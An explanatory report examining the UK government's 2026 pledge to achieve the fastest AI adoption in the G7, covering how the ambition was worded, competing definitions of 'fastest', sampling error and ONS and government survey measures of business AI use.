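# Measuring the UK's pledge of the fastest AI adoption in the G7

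## What the Chancellor pledged and what was left undefined

On 17 March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then the UK's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), said she wanted Britain to adopt artificial intelligence faster than any other member of the G7. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies: the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Adopting AI means using it, as distinct from inventing it or building the data centres that run it. Statisticians measure adoption as the share of a defined group (firms, workers or residents) that reports or shows use of AI in a defined period. A figure such as "20% of firms" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which firms, which AI and what period it covers, and comparing the seven countries requires the same definitions and period for each.

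The chancellor made the pledge in the Mais Lecture at Bayes Business School in London, a customary platform for chancellors. In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) argued that the UK had suffered the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any G7 economy since the 2008 financial crisis, and set out three "big choices" for growth: the regions, AI and innovation, and a closer relationship with Europe. The AI strategy had four parts. Britain would build enough computing power to avoid depending too heavily on others. It would compete where its firms were already strong, such as chip design and cyber security. Businesses and public services would adopt AI sooner, and workers would get the skills to benefit from it.

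Adoption came third in that list, and the pledge took one sentence. Reeves justified it by saying the productivity gains would keep Britain's leading sectors ahead of their competitors. She then named some supporting measures: a strategy for AI in science, funding for adoption in AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres), uses of AI in hospitals, schools and social care, and an adoption summit later in the year.

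The government announced £2.5 billion the same day, with £500 million for British AI companies and £2 billion for quantum technology. Little of it paid for anyone to adopt AI. In June, ministers announced a package of more than £200 million specifically for adoption (UK government, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*). About half was for BridgeAI, which matches businesses with British AI suppliers.

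### One ambition in several wordings

Ministers and officials restated the ambition repeatedly over the next three months, seldom in the same words. The UK government issued *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* to the press on the morning of the lecture. In April a minister in the House of Lords gave a version in a written answer about productivity (Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, gave another in June in reply to a question about broadband (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The Chancellor returned to the theme three days later at the promised summit (Reeves, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). The government published a policy paper the same day, *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026).

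| Date (2026) | Source | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Reeves, lecture | "the fastest rate of AI adoption of any country in the G7" | "We want" |
| 17 March | UK government, press release | "the fastest adoption of AI in the G7" | "will see" |
| 28 April | Lloyd, written answer | "the fastest rate of AI adoption in the G7" | "ambition" |
| 5 June | Narayan, written answer | "the leading adopter of AI in the G7" | "committed to ensuring" |
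| 8 June | Reeves, summit | "the fastest adopter of AI in the G7" | "I want" |
| 8 June | UK government, interim response | "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7" | "ambition" |

The press office changed the Chancellor's "want" to "will", which turned a wish into a forecast. Narayan's version differs more from the original, because the leading adopter is most naturally the country with the highest rate of AI use, while the fastest could be a country where use started low and is rising quickly. While Keir Starmer was still prime minister, Narayan also told PoliticsHome that Britain could move "furthest and fastest in the world" by being "the world's best adoption nation", which keeps the reference to speed but compares Britain with the whole world instead of the G7.

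Ministers published no technical note defining the pledge, so its meaning has to be inferred from the phrases they used. The differences in wording may only be paraphrase, since nobody suggested that policy had changed between Narayan's answer on a Friday and the summit on the Monday.

They did not specify in any of the six who must do the adopting. In the lecture, Reeves mentioned small, medium and large businesses and public services. A count of firms can rank countries differently from a count of workers, since it gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. They also did not define AI. A survey limited to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request) will miss a factory's machine-vision system, which a broader survey would count. They gave no baseline for March 2026 for the UK or the six countries it is supposed to beat, and named no data source.

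They set no end date either, so there is no point at which the pledge could be judged to have failed. The government did set dated, numerical targets in related areas. It promised in the interim response to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and Narayan gave a target of 99% gigabit broadband coverage by 2032 in the same answer that mentions the "leading adopter".

Ministers did give an economic reason for the ambition. They relied on an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth. Lloyd put the gain at £55 billion to £140 billion of output by 2030, whereas Reeves told the summit that it could reach £140 billion by 2035. These figures project what adoption might be worth and do not measure how much has happened. The industry body techUK launched an AI Adoption Coalition in June and undertook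 to hold the government to account for delivering the ambition, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, but there was no official number against which to judge progress.

### The nearest thing to an official yardstick

The government came closest to stating where the UK stood on 8 June, in its interim response to the AI Champions' plans. The Champions were eight people whom ministers had appointed to work out how particular industries, from life sciences to advanced manufacturing, could make more use of AI. In the response, the government repeated the G7 ambition and described business adoption in the UK as comparable with that of "its European peers, such as Germany, Netherlands, Belgium". It also placed the UK among the top 10 to 15 countries in the world for use by individuals.

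The paper gives no percentages for either comparison and cites its sources in footnotes. For businesses, it cites Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) and BICS (the Office for National Statistics' fortnightly survey of UK firms). For individuals, it cites publications by Microsoft and Anthropic, which both sell AI and publish estimates of its use by country.

This evidence is a weak test of the pledge. Germany is the only one of the three named peers in the G7, so the comparison leaves out France, Italy, the United States, Canada and Japan, and being comparable with Germany does not mean being ahead of it. The ranking for individuals is even vaguer, because the nine countries above tenth place could include all six of the UK's G7 rivals or none of them. Both comparisons also measure the level of use at one time, not how fast it was growing. To its credit, the government did not claim that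 the UK was leading.

The UK government also argued that the real gains come from "deep adoption", which depends on how much of their work firms and people use AI for, not just how many use it at all. It wrote that many firms use AI for existing tasks such as drafting emails or writing code, but that the larger gains come from redesigning how the business works. It judged that intensive use across the economy was still some way off. On this reasoning, Britain could rank first in the G7 on a simple count of users and still miss most of the benefit ministers wanted.

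Ministers took the same position when they gave evidence to MPs on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Asked for the government's theory of growth, Narayan replied that it had focused mostly on adoption and diffusion, and that it cared about spread across places and people as well as the total effect on productivity. Blair McDougall, whose brief covered small businesses, told the committee that adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow". A single national percentage would show how widespread adoption was, but not how shallow.

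### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute was the government body most likely to supply the missing measure. Reeves announced it in the Mais Lecture as a way to monitor AI's effects on productivity and the labour market. She modelled it on the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangers. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), set it up as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The Institute's job is to improve the evidence that departments use, and it does not set policy.

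The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the Institute's research plan, includes much of the UK work needed to test the pledge. Staff are to build dashboards of AI adoption for use across government, support the Office for National Statistics in measuring AI's economic effects, and seek private data on how people use AI models. They will also study what determines "the pace, pattern and depth of adoption" in UK firms, sectors and regions. But the plan contains no G7 league table and no target. The Institute's work centres on the UK and draws on evidence from other advanced economies where that helps.

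Two sets of promises are meant to supply it with data. Companies made one set in the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), which had 33 signatories in the June press release and 37 on the agreement's own page, including BT, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and Octopus Energy. They agreed to share aggregated data on their use of AI and to meet again after six months, in December 2026. Firms choose what to share, and the agreement has no common set of questions. The list also leans towards large companies, several of which, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Oracle, sell AI. Economists could learn a good deal from these firms about how big organisations reorganise their work, but they could not calculate an adoption rate, because firms that volunteer to describe their use of AI are not a representative sample of British business.

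The other promise came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, in a joint statement with the UK government. The companies agreed to share insights about AI use throughout the UK economy, building on what they already publish, and the government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. Company data could be more useful for an international ranking, because these companies have customers in many countries and can count them the same way everywhere. But the statement covers only use in the UK, and it does not list the datasets or set a timetable for delivering them. The government also acknowledged the main weakness of such records, which is that any one company's data covers only part of AI use.

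### After the change of prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The new government kept the policy of promoting adoption, but its main AI announcements that summer did not include the goal of being the fastest in the G7. The people and departments behind the pledge also changed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one of the Institute's two parent bodies, and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings. John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor.

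On 24 July the government launched an AI Taskforce, chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce directs AI strategy and leads on adoption across the public sector. Burnham said its aim was growth "in every postcode". The announcement contains no comparison with other countries.

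On 31 August, Healey confirmed in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* that the AI Economics Institute would continue, and that the UK planned to open it to cooperation with G7 countries on sharing information and evidence. This plan is more relevant to the pledge than anything else the new government announced, because the seven governments could agree on common questions if they pooled their evidence. Healey did not mention a ranking, and the release does not repeat any of the earlier wordings of the pledge.

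The autumn Budget focused more on AI safety and British technology firms than on adoption. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for these two areas. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had included £10 million a year for studying how AI will reshape jobs and industry, compared with £165 million for biosecurity and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. It presents adoption largely as something that better security would encourage.

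Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, reported that in November the government revised its forecast of AI's economic value to £120 billion by 2030, and that Narayan had acknowledged that an earlier figure of £400 billion came from a report Google commissioned. By early December ministers appeared neither to have withdrawn the G7 ambition nor to have said how they would measure it.

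The government still supported AI adoption. The Cabinet Office was still updating its *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) in mid-November, and Narayan wrote a foreword for the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), a collection of essays by business leaders, politicians and academics. The book's introduction refers to Britain becoming "one of the world's most successful adopters", a looser goal than the fastest adoption in the G7. One of the essays, by the UK chief economist of Boston Consulting Group, is titled "Depth over speed".

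## Four ways to be the fastest

Ministers did not define "fastest", which has at least four reasonable meanings for adoption rates. The fastest country could be the one with the highest level of use, the largest rise in percentage points, or the largest proportional rise. It could also be the first to reach a fixed threshold, such as half of firms using AI.

These measures can easily rank countries differently. In an invented example, the share of firms using AI rises in one year from 40% to 46% in country A, from 20% to 28% in country B, and from 8% to 14% in country C. In the formulas, p₀ is the adoption rate at the start of the year and p₁ is the rate at the end.

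| Reading | Formula | A | B | C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | p₁ | 46% | 28% | 14% | A |
| Largest percentage-point change | p₁ − p₀ | 6 | 8 | 6 | B |
| Largest proportional growth | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.75 | C |
| Earliest arrival at half of firms | first date when p ≥ 50% | 8 months away | 2¾ years away | 6 years away | A |

All three countries can claim to be the fastest. The last row is a forecast because none has reached half yet. It assumes each keeps adding the same number of points every year.

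The level is the easiest of these to read, but it includes all adoption before the year in question, so A may have gained most of its 40% long ago and now be slowing down. The point change means that, for every 100 firms in B, eight more were using AI at the end of the year than at the start. Proportional growth is the easiest measure to lead from a low base. A country that went from 1% to 3% would have tripled its rate and beaten all three on this measure, although only two more firms in every 100 would be using AI.

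Economists have long measured the speed of adoption by the time taken to reach a threshold. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield studied how twelve innovations spread among large American coal, steel, brewing and railway firms. Half the firms had adopted an innovation after 7.8 years on average, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years, according to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021). Anthropic (2025) made a similar comparison, writing that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two.

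Such comparisons need a starting date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which for AI means ChatGPT. That works for generative AI in the G7, where ChatGPT became available in each country at about the same time, but older kinds of AI, such as machine vision in factories, have no obvious launch date. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, avoids the problem by measuring how long a technology took to spread from a quarter of American households to three quarters. Clothes washers took over 40 years and video recorders less than ten.

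### Why latecomers seem to grow faster

When economists plot the share of people or firms using a new technology against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S, almost flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again when few potential users remain. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1898, and Hall estimates that their share levelled off at around 90% some four decades later.

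The shape has two main explanations. One is that firms differ in how much they stand to gain, so as the technology gets cheaper, the few with the most to gain adopt it first, followed by the large group in the middle and then the few with the least. The other is that firms all stand to gain equally but hear about the technology from one another, so adoption speeds up as the number of users grows and slows when few non-users remain. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls the second explanation, known as the epidemic model, the more common of the two.

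The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

p = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling where adoption stops, a sets how early the curve takes off and b sets how steeply it climbs. In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted this formula to the spread of hybrid corn through 132 American farming districts. Stokey reports that it explained more than 90% of the variation in every district.

If adoption follows this curve, b is the natural measure of speed, but neither the point change nor proportional growth measures it directly. The points a country adds in a short period are roughly b × p × (1 − p/K), which is largest halfway to the ceiling. Its proportional growth is roughly b × (1 − p/K), which is largest when hardly anyone has adopted and falls towards zero near the ceiling. A country that started later can therefore have faster proportional growth than the leader even if both follow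 the same curve.

Log-odds partly correct for this. The odds of adoption are the number of users divided by the number of non-users, p/(1 − p). At 20% there is one user for every four non-users, so the odds are 0.25. If the ceiling is 100%, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by exactly b each year wherever the country is on the curve. In the example:

- A goes from −0.405 to −0.160, a rise of about 0.25.
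- B goes from −1.386 to −0.944, a rise of about 0.44.
- C goes from −2.442 to −1.815, a rise of about 0.63.

C is still the fastest in log-odds, but by a smaller margin. Its rate grew by 75% and A's by 15%, a ratio of five to one, while its log-odds rose only about two and a half times as much as A's.

To see the bias on its own, suppose all three countries had moved at B's pace of 0.44. C would have gone from 8% to about 12%, and A from 40% to about 51%. C would still have ranked first on proportional growth, at 1.49 against 1.40 for B and 1.27 for A, and A would have ranked first on point change, with 11 points against 8 for B and 4 for C. A fourth country that started at 90% and moved at the same underlying pace would have reached only 93% and come last on both measures.

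The correction is only partial because it depends on the ceiling. Suppose 40% of firms will never have a use for AI, so the ceiling, K, is 60%. The right formula is then ln(p/(K − p)), and the three rises become 0.50, 0.56 and 0.68. A's figure doubles because 46% is now most of the way to the ceiling.

Nobody knows the ceiling for AI, and it may be moving. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that each wave of new capabilities raises the ceiling, so a single curve with a fixed ceiling will underestimate it. A logistic curve also fits AI much less closely than it fitted corn. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted one to McKinsey's global survey of companies from 2017 to 2025, and it explained only 70% of the variation. Log-odds are a good check on the simpler measures, but they assume a curve that AI has so far followed only roughly.

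Real data can also produce different winners depending on the measure. Between 2023 and 2025, AI use in OECD countries rose from 7% to 17.5% of small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% of large ones, according to the International Council for Small Business article *SME AI adoption gap widens*. Small firms had the faster proportional growth, with their adoption rate multiplying by 2.5 against 1.7 for large firms. Large firms gained more percentage points, 21.7 against 10.5, and were the only group to pass half. The increases in log-odds were close, at 1.04 for small firms and 0.91 for large ones, so most of the difference between the measures comes from the groups' starting adoption rates.

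### When a two-point lead means nothing

These calculations treat adoption rates as exact, but statisticians estimate them from samples. The standard error is the typical gap between a sample estimate and the true rate. For a simple random sample of n firms, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the adoption rate. If A surveys 1,000 firms each time, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for its 40% rate and 1.6 for its 46% rate.

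A change over time contains both errors. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

SE of change = √(SE₀² + SE₁²)

That gives 2.2 points for A's rise of 6. The same calculation for B, also with 1,000 firms each time, gives 1.9 points for its rise of 8.

B was the fastest on this measure because its rise was two points larger than A's. That lead is a difference between two uncertain numbers, so the same rule gives it a standard error of √(2.2² + 1.9²), or about 2.9 points. Statisticians usually allow roughly two standard errors either way, which puts B's true lead between minus 3.7 and plus 7.7 points, so A may well have risen faster than B. Distinguishing a two-point lead from noise would take about 8,200 firms in each of the four surveys.

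The ranking by level is much more reliable. A leads B by 18 points at the end of the year, with a standard error of about 2.1, so sampling error could not plausibly reverse their order. A ranking by change is closer to the ordinary meaning of "fastest", but it needs far better data. Measuring change in log-odds doesn't help, because C's lead over B is then 0.19, with a standard error of 0.18.

Survey designers can reduce the error by questioning the same firms both times, because many of the sample's peculiarities then cancel out. But if the firms that reply are keener on AI than those that don't, or if the question's wording changes between rounds, the error will be larger than the formula gives, and a larger sample won't fix that.

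### Breadth and depth

The four readings all begin with a count of users, which measures the breadth of adoption. Counting is useful because a statistics office can put a yes-or-no question to similar firms in every country, and Eurostat (2025) describes the aim of its yearly enterprise survey as "harmonised and comparable information". But *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, points out that many products now contain AI or claim to, which makes it hard to say what counts.

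The bigger objection is that a firm with one chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. At the Business and Trade Committee's hearing in July 2026, the MP John Cooper told ministers about a household-name company that had approached Newcastle University and said "Give us AI", with no idea what it wanted. If that company had bought and used a single chatbot licence, a survey could have recorded it as an adopter.

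Measuring the depth of adoption can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one in ten of the firms using AI in A has reorganised its work around the technology, compared with one in four in B. Deep adopters are then 4.6% of all firms in A and 7% in B, even though a far larger share of A's firms use AI.

The UK government argued for "deep adoption" on the grounds that most of the benefit of earlier technologies went to those who adopted them most effectively, not to those who developed them. One of its examples of deep adoption was a production line that adjusts its maintenance and energy use in real time. McDougall, the minister who called adoption shallow, said this was because people were still experimenting and were unsure how far to trust AI. Survey evidence from early 2026 fits that description. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) found that over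 half of small and medium-sized UK firms used AI, but only about one in ten had a system built for its own operations.

Kieran Fernandes, executive dean of Durham University Business School, made a similar argument in an article responding to the pledge. He thinks Britain can become the fastest adopter in the G7, provided it treats adoption as diffusion, meaning the spread of working capability through firms, public services and regions. Besides buying tools, an organisation has to see what they are good for, adapt them, redesign its processes around them and keep using them.

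Fernandes sets four conditions for success: making diffusion a national productivity priority, improving management and workforce skills, directing policy at regions such as the North of England, and supporting the universities and other bodies that help firms experiment. But he offers no way to measure whether Britain has beaten the other six countries.

Economic history strengthens the argument for depth. US factories took about 40 years to switch fully to electric power, partly because they had to redesign their layouts and reassign tasks to benefit from it. Hall also cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. So when a survey records that a firm has bought a technology, the firm may be at the start of a long and expensive process.

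*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) tracked 25 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. Poor countries' lag behind rich ones in first adopting a technology shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used it widened, and that widening accounted for the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century. This is a strong reason not to judge the pledge by arrival dates alone.

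It is weaker evidence for depth as ministers use the word. Comin and Mestieri infer intensity from a country's total use of a technology relative to the size of its economy, such as telephone lines per unit of GDP. That measure rises when more people use the technology, as well as when each user uses it more. They also compared rich countries with poor ones, and all seven G7 members are in their rich group.

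However, depth of adoption is much harder to compare across countries because there is no agreed unit. The government tests whether a firm has redesigned how it works, while the consultancy BCG also looks for custom or specialised tools in place of off-the-shelf ones. A firm that runs every department on a standard chatbot might pass the government's test but fail BCG's.

The G7 has a scheme that sorts smaller firms by how complex their AI tools are and, separately, by how much of the business uses them. In *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), "novices" use simple tools for isolated tasks, "optimisers" use AI more systematically across the firm, "explorers" try customised systems on a limited scale, and "transformers" embed AI in most of their operations. The blueprint warns that the scheme is "not meant to serve as a universal or permanent approach".

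The OECD tried a version of it on more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms between late 2025 and early 2026. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports that 61% used AI, that 76% of those users were novices and that only 3.6% were in the top category. Among Japanese firms, 23% of those using AI throughout the business said it had transformed their results, against 2% of those using it for isolated tasks. This supports the case for depth, but the results are self-reported, and firms already doing well may have been readier to use AI throughout the business.

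The survey cannot rank the G7. It had 1,376 responses from Japan but only 59 from the UK, 26 from Canada and 23 from the United States. If about half the firms in the UK and the US were deep users, the gap between the two countries would have to exceed roughly 24 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error. That figure assumes a random sample, but the OECD reached firms through online platforms, which passed the questionnaire to their own business customers.

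## How the UK counts firms that use AI

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) was surveying British firms about AI on the day Reeves made her pledge. The survey, which ran from 16 to 29 March 2026, found that 26% of firms were using at least one AI technology, up 8 percentage points in a year. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate was 45%, up 13 points. The ONS published these figures on 2 April in *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), and they are the obvious UK baseline for the pledge.

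The figures come from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS), which the ONS started during the Covid-19 pandemic to find out quickly how businesses were coping. The questionnaire goes out twice a month and covers subjects from energy prices to US tariffs. The ONS said in reply to a freedom of information request that it includes the AI questions once a quarter. It classes the results as "official statistics in development" and advises caution in using them.

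### From a sample to a percentage

The ONS draws its sample from the Inter-Departmental Business Register, a government list of UK businesses. It selects every firm with 250 or more employees and a random sample of smaller ones, about 39,000 in all. It writes to each firm and asks it to answer online, but does not specify who should fill in the form. The ONS acknowledges in its guide to the survey's methods that this raises the risk of error on more specific questions (ONS, 2024). In a large company, whoever replies may not know what software other departments use.

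Replying is voluntary, and the response rate was 26.7% in June 2026, according to the ONS's *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). The article also gives 38,637 as the number of businesses that responded, but that is almost exactly the number the ONS contacts. The number of replies is much more likely to be about 10,300, which is 26.7% of 38,637. An earlier wave supports this reading, because the ONS recorded 7,669 replies and a response rate of 19.7%, which implies that it contacted about 38,900 firms.

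The ONS then weights the replies so that they represent all firms in the industries it covers. It sorts firms into groups by industry, size and country, and divides the number of firms in each group by the number that replied. If a group contains 10,000 firms and 50 reply, each reply counts as 200 firms.

Firms with fewer than ten employees make up 90% of UK businesses but only about 10% of survey replies. Their replies therefore carry large weights, and the headline rate depends mostly on about 1,000 of these firms. In June 2026, 28% of firms this small used AI, compared with 35% of those with ten or more employees and 29% of all firms. The ONS leaves these firms out of some of its AI estimates because their large weights can have a disproportionate effect on the totals.

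If the 1,000 or so small firms were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way on the March headline figure, and a little over 3 points on a change between two independent waves. The 8-point rise in the year to March 2026 is well outside that margin, but the one-point rise since December is within it.

Nonresponse bias is harder to correct than sampling error. Weighting adjusts for the industries and sizes of the firms that reply, but not for their interest in technology. If the rate of AI use were 5 percentage points lower among firms that ignored the survey than among those that answered, the true rate would be nearly 4 points below the published one. The published rate could also be too low, and nobody has measured the bias for the AI questions. Estimates of change are less affected, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels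 out.

### A list in place of a definition

BICS has no definition of AI. Instead, the ONS gives firms a list and asks which of the technologies they "currently use". In ONS (2026), the March questionnaire, firms could choose from six technologies or write in another:

- large language models that write text (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT)
- tools that create images and other visual content
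- machine learning applied to data
- machine learning applied to images
- robotics
- self-driving vehicles

Firms can also answer that they are not sure or that they use no AI. A firm that ticks at least one technology counts as an AI user, however little it uses that technology.

The choice of applications listed in the survey can change the result considerably. In an earlier round, the ONS asked about a different set and found that 16% of firms used at least one, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest ONS data shows that 10% of UK businesses plan to adopt AI*. Spam filters were the most common, at 11%, compared with 4% for chatbots. In September 2023 the ONS introduced the present question, which has no separate entry for spam filters, and the rate was 9%.

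The current list could overcount or undercount firms that use AI. Some firms may tick "robotics" for machines with no AI in them. Others may use AI every day without knowing it, because it is built into their accounting or email software. Staff may also use chatbots without telling anyone, which probably helps explain why, in May and June 2026, the ONS found that 55% of employed people said they used AI for work or education, against 35% of firms with ten or more employees. The figures are not directly comparable, because the one for workers includes study and gives large employers more weight.

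### Who is left out

BICS covers most private industries, but it excludes finance and insurance, agriculture, oil and gas extraction, and energy generation and supply. It also leaves out public administration and defence, and publicly provided education and health.

Finance is probably the most important omission among private firms. In the government's adoption survey of early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, compared with 16% of all firms. Leaving finance out therefore probably makes the BICS rate too low, but not by much, because the headline rate counts firms and relatively few are in finance. If finance made up 3% of all firms and half of those used AI, adding them would raise the March figure by less than one percentage point. The effect on the rate for large firms could be greater, since banks and insurers are often big employers. This can't be checked with BICS,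 because the ONS has no BICS data on banks or fund managers.

Leaving out agriculture probably has the opposite effect, raising the headline adoption rate. In interviews for the 2025 survey, several farming and construction businesses said they were reluctant to take up new technology. Oil, gas and energy firms are too few to change the rate much.

BICS leaves out public bodies. This does not bias its figure for private firms, but Reeves also wanted public services to adopt AI, and BICS cannot show whether they have. It is unclear how including them would change the rate. Private education had one of the highest rates of AI use in the June survey, so including state schools and colleges might raise the overall rate, but private training companies may be very different from state schools.

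### The rate since 2023

The ONS has asked its current question about AI use since September 2023. The table shows the share of firms using AI in selected survey waves. The two figures for March 2025 are calculated from the changes the ONS reported a year later.

| Survey date | All firms | Firms with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2023 | 9% | under 20% |
| Late March 2025 | 18% | 32% |
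| 15–28 December 2025 | 25% | 44% |
| 16–29 March 2026 | 26% | 45% |
| 15–28 June 2026 (after the pledge) | 29% | 49% |

The December figures, which the ONS published on 8 January, were the latest available to Reeves when she gave the lecture. The ONS published the June figures on 2 July.

AI adoption seems to have sped up slightly. The share of all firms using AI rose by 9 percentage points in the 18 months to March 2025, or about 6 points a year, and by 8 points in the following year. The rise was fairly steady, with the ONS recording 23% in September 2025. In the year before the pledge, the share rose by 13 points among large firms and 8 points among all firms, but the proportional growth was almost the same, at 41% and 44%.

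Firms with ten or more employees are the more useful group for comparisons with other countries, because official surveys abroad usually exclude smaller firms. The share of these firms using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, an average of just over 8 percentage points a year. The ONS bulletin for March has no figure for this group, but it would be about 32% if the group's lead over all firms was 6 points, as it was in June.

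The Scottish Government's *Business Insights and Conditions in Scotland (wave 153)* (2026) provides a partial check on that estimate. It uses the same March survey and reports that 30.2% of firms with ten or more employees and a presence in Scotland used AI. An estimate in the low thirties for the whole UK therefore looks about right.

Another ONS survey, the Management and Expectations Survey, independently supports the starting point. It went to more than 53,000 firms with ten or more employees in 2023. *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) uses this survey and finds that 10% of firms used AI, close to the 12% in BICS. Like BICS, the survey excludes finance, agriculture and the public sector, so it cannot show how much leaving them out affects the figure.

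BICS also asks firms about their plans, but the answers are a poor guide to the headline rate. In December 2025, 15% of firms said they planned to adopt at least one AI technology within three months, and the adoption rate rose by one percentage point by March. In March 2026, 18% had such plans, the highest share since the question began, and the rate rose by 3 points by June. Many of these firms may have already been using AI and planning to add another technology, and others may not have gone ahead.

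### Evidence on depth

The ONS's only measure of depth that goes back to 2023 is the average number of listed technologies each AI-using firm reports. Among firms with ten or more employees, this average rose from about 1.4 in September 2023 to about 1.6 in June 2026, while the share of firms using AI nearly tripled. The ONS concluded that adoption had been "relatively shallow".

In June, 18% of these firms used large language models, 16% used visual content creation, 12% used machine learning for data, 6% used machine learning for images, and 2% each used robotics and other technologies. Those shares add up to 56%, and dividing by the 35% of firms that used any AI gives an average of 1.6 technologies per AI-using firm.

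The average number of types of AI technology that firms use is a weak measure of depth, as the ONS recognises, because it doesn't reflect how much a firm does with each. A law firm that rebuilt all its work around one language model would score 1, while a firm that made one picture and one advert with AI would score 2. The average can also stay low when many firms start using AI at once, since new users tend to begin with one tool.

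In June 2026 the ONS therefore added two more direct questions. Of the firms with ten or more employees that use AI, only 10% said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all firms that size. The share was 17% among users with fewer than ten employees and 9% among those with 250 or more. Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but those that use it are less likely to say they use it extensively.

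The other new question was about staff use of AI. The ONS reported that in 15% of firms with ten or more employees, more than half the workforce used AI in their daily work. It is unclear from the article whether this means 15% of all such firms or of those that use AI. The second reading fits better with the figure for extensive use, and would put the share of all firms that size at about 5%. Large firms were much more likely to be unsure of the answer to both questions, and the ONS treats the results as early indications.

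Other BICS answers are also consistent with shallow use. About 60% of firms said they used AI to improve existing operations, and far fewer used it to develop new products or enter new markets. In manufacturing, retail and hospitality, firms most commonly adopted AI through free software. Only 11% of firms with ten or more employees said that more than half their workforce had received AI training. In March, 5% of firms using AI said it had led them to cut staff, little changed from December.

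### The government's own adoption surveys

Ministers also have a survey devoted to AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025. It found that 16% of firms used AI. A second survey, in early 2026, found that 32% did. Another government survey, mainly about how businesses use data, also included questions about AI that winter.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies | Method | Firms using AI |
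|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICS | 16–29 March 2026 | roughly 10,000 | Online | 26% |
| AI adoption survey 2026 | 7 January–21 April 2026 | 3,503 | Phone | 32% |
| UK Business Data Survey | October 2025–January 2026 | 4,450 | Phone or online | about 35% |
| AI adoption survey 2025 | 12 February–2 May 2025 | 3,500 | Phone | 16% |

The first adoption survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), covered private firms with at least five employees. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology and checked that they knew the subject before continuing. As in BICS, a firm counted as an AI user if it used at least one AI technology. Unlike BICS, the survey included finance, agriculture and energy, but it excluded all of education and health, including private providers. DSIT acknowledged that its approach would miss "shadow AI", the AI tools staff use without their employer's knowledge.

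The second survey took place in the months around the pledge. Burnham had abolished DSIT by the time the results were published on 29 October 2026, so the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) released them as the *AI adoption survey 2026*. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that adoption had doubled from 16% to 32% in a year and was 45% in real estate.

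The two surveys are similar enough in design to make the comparison reasonable. Both interviewed about 3,500 firms by phone at a similar time of year. The full report, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), describes the second survey as returning to the same topics to see how adoption had changed. The 16-point rise is also far too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of the change would be about one point with simple random samples of this size.

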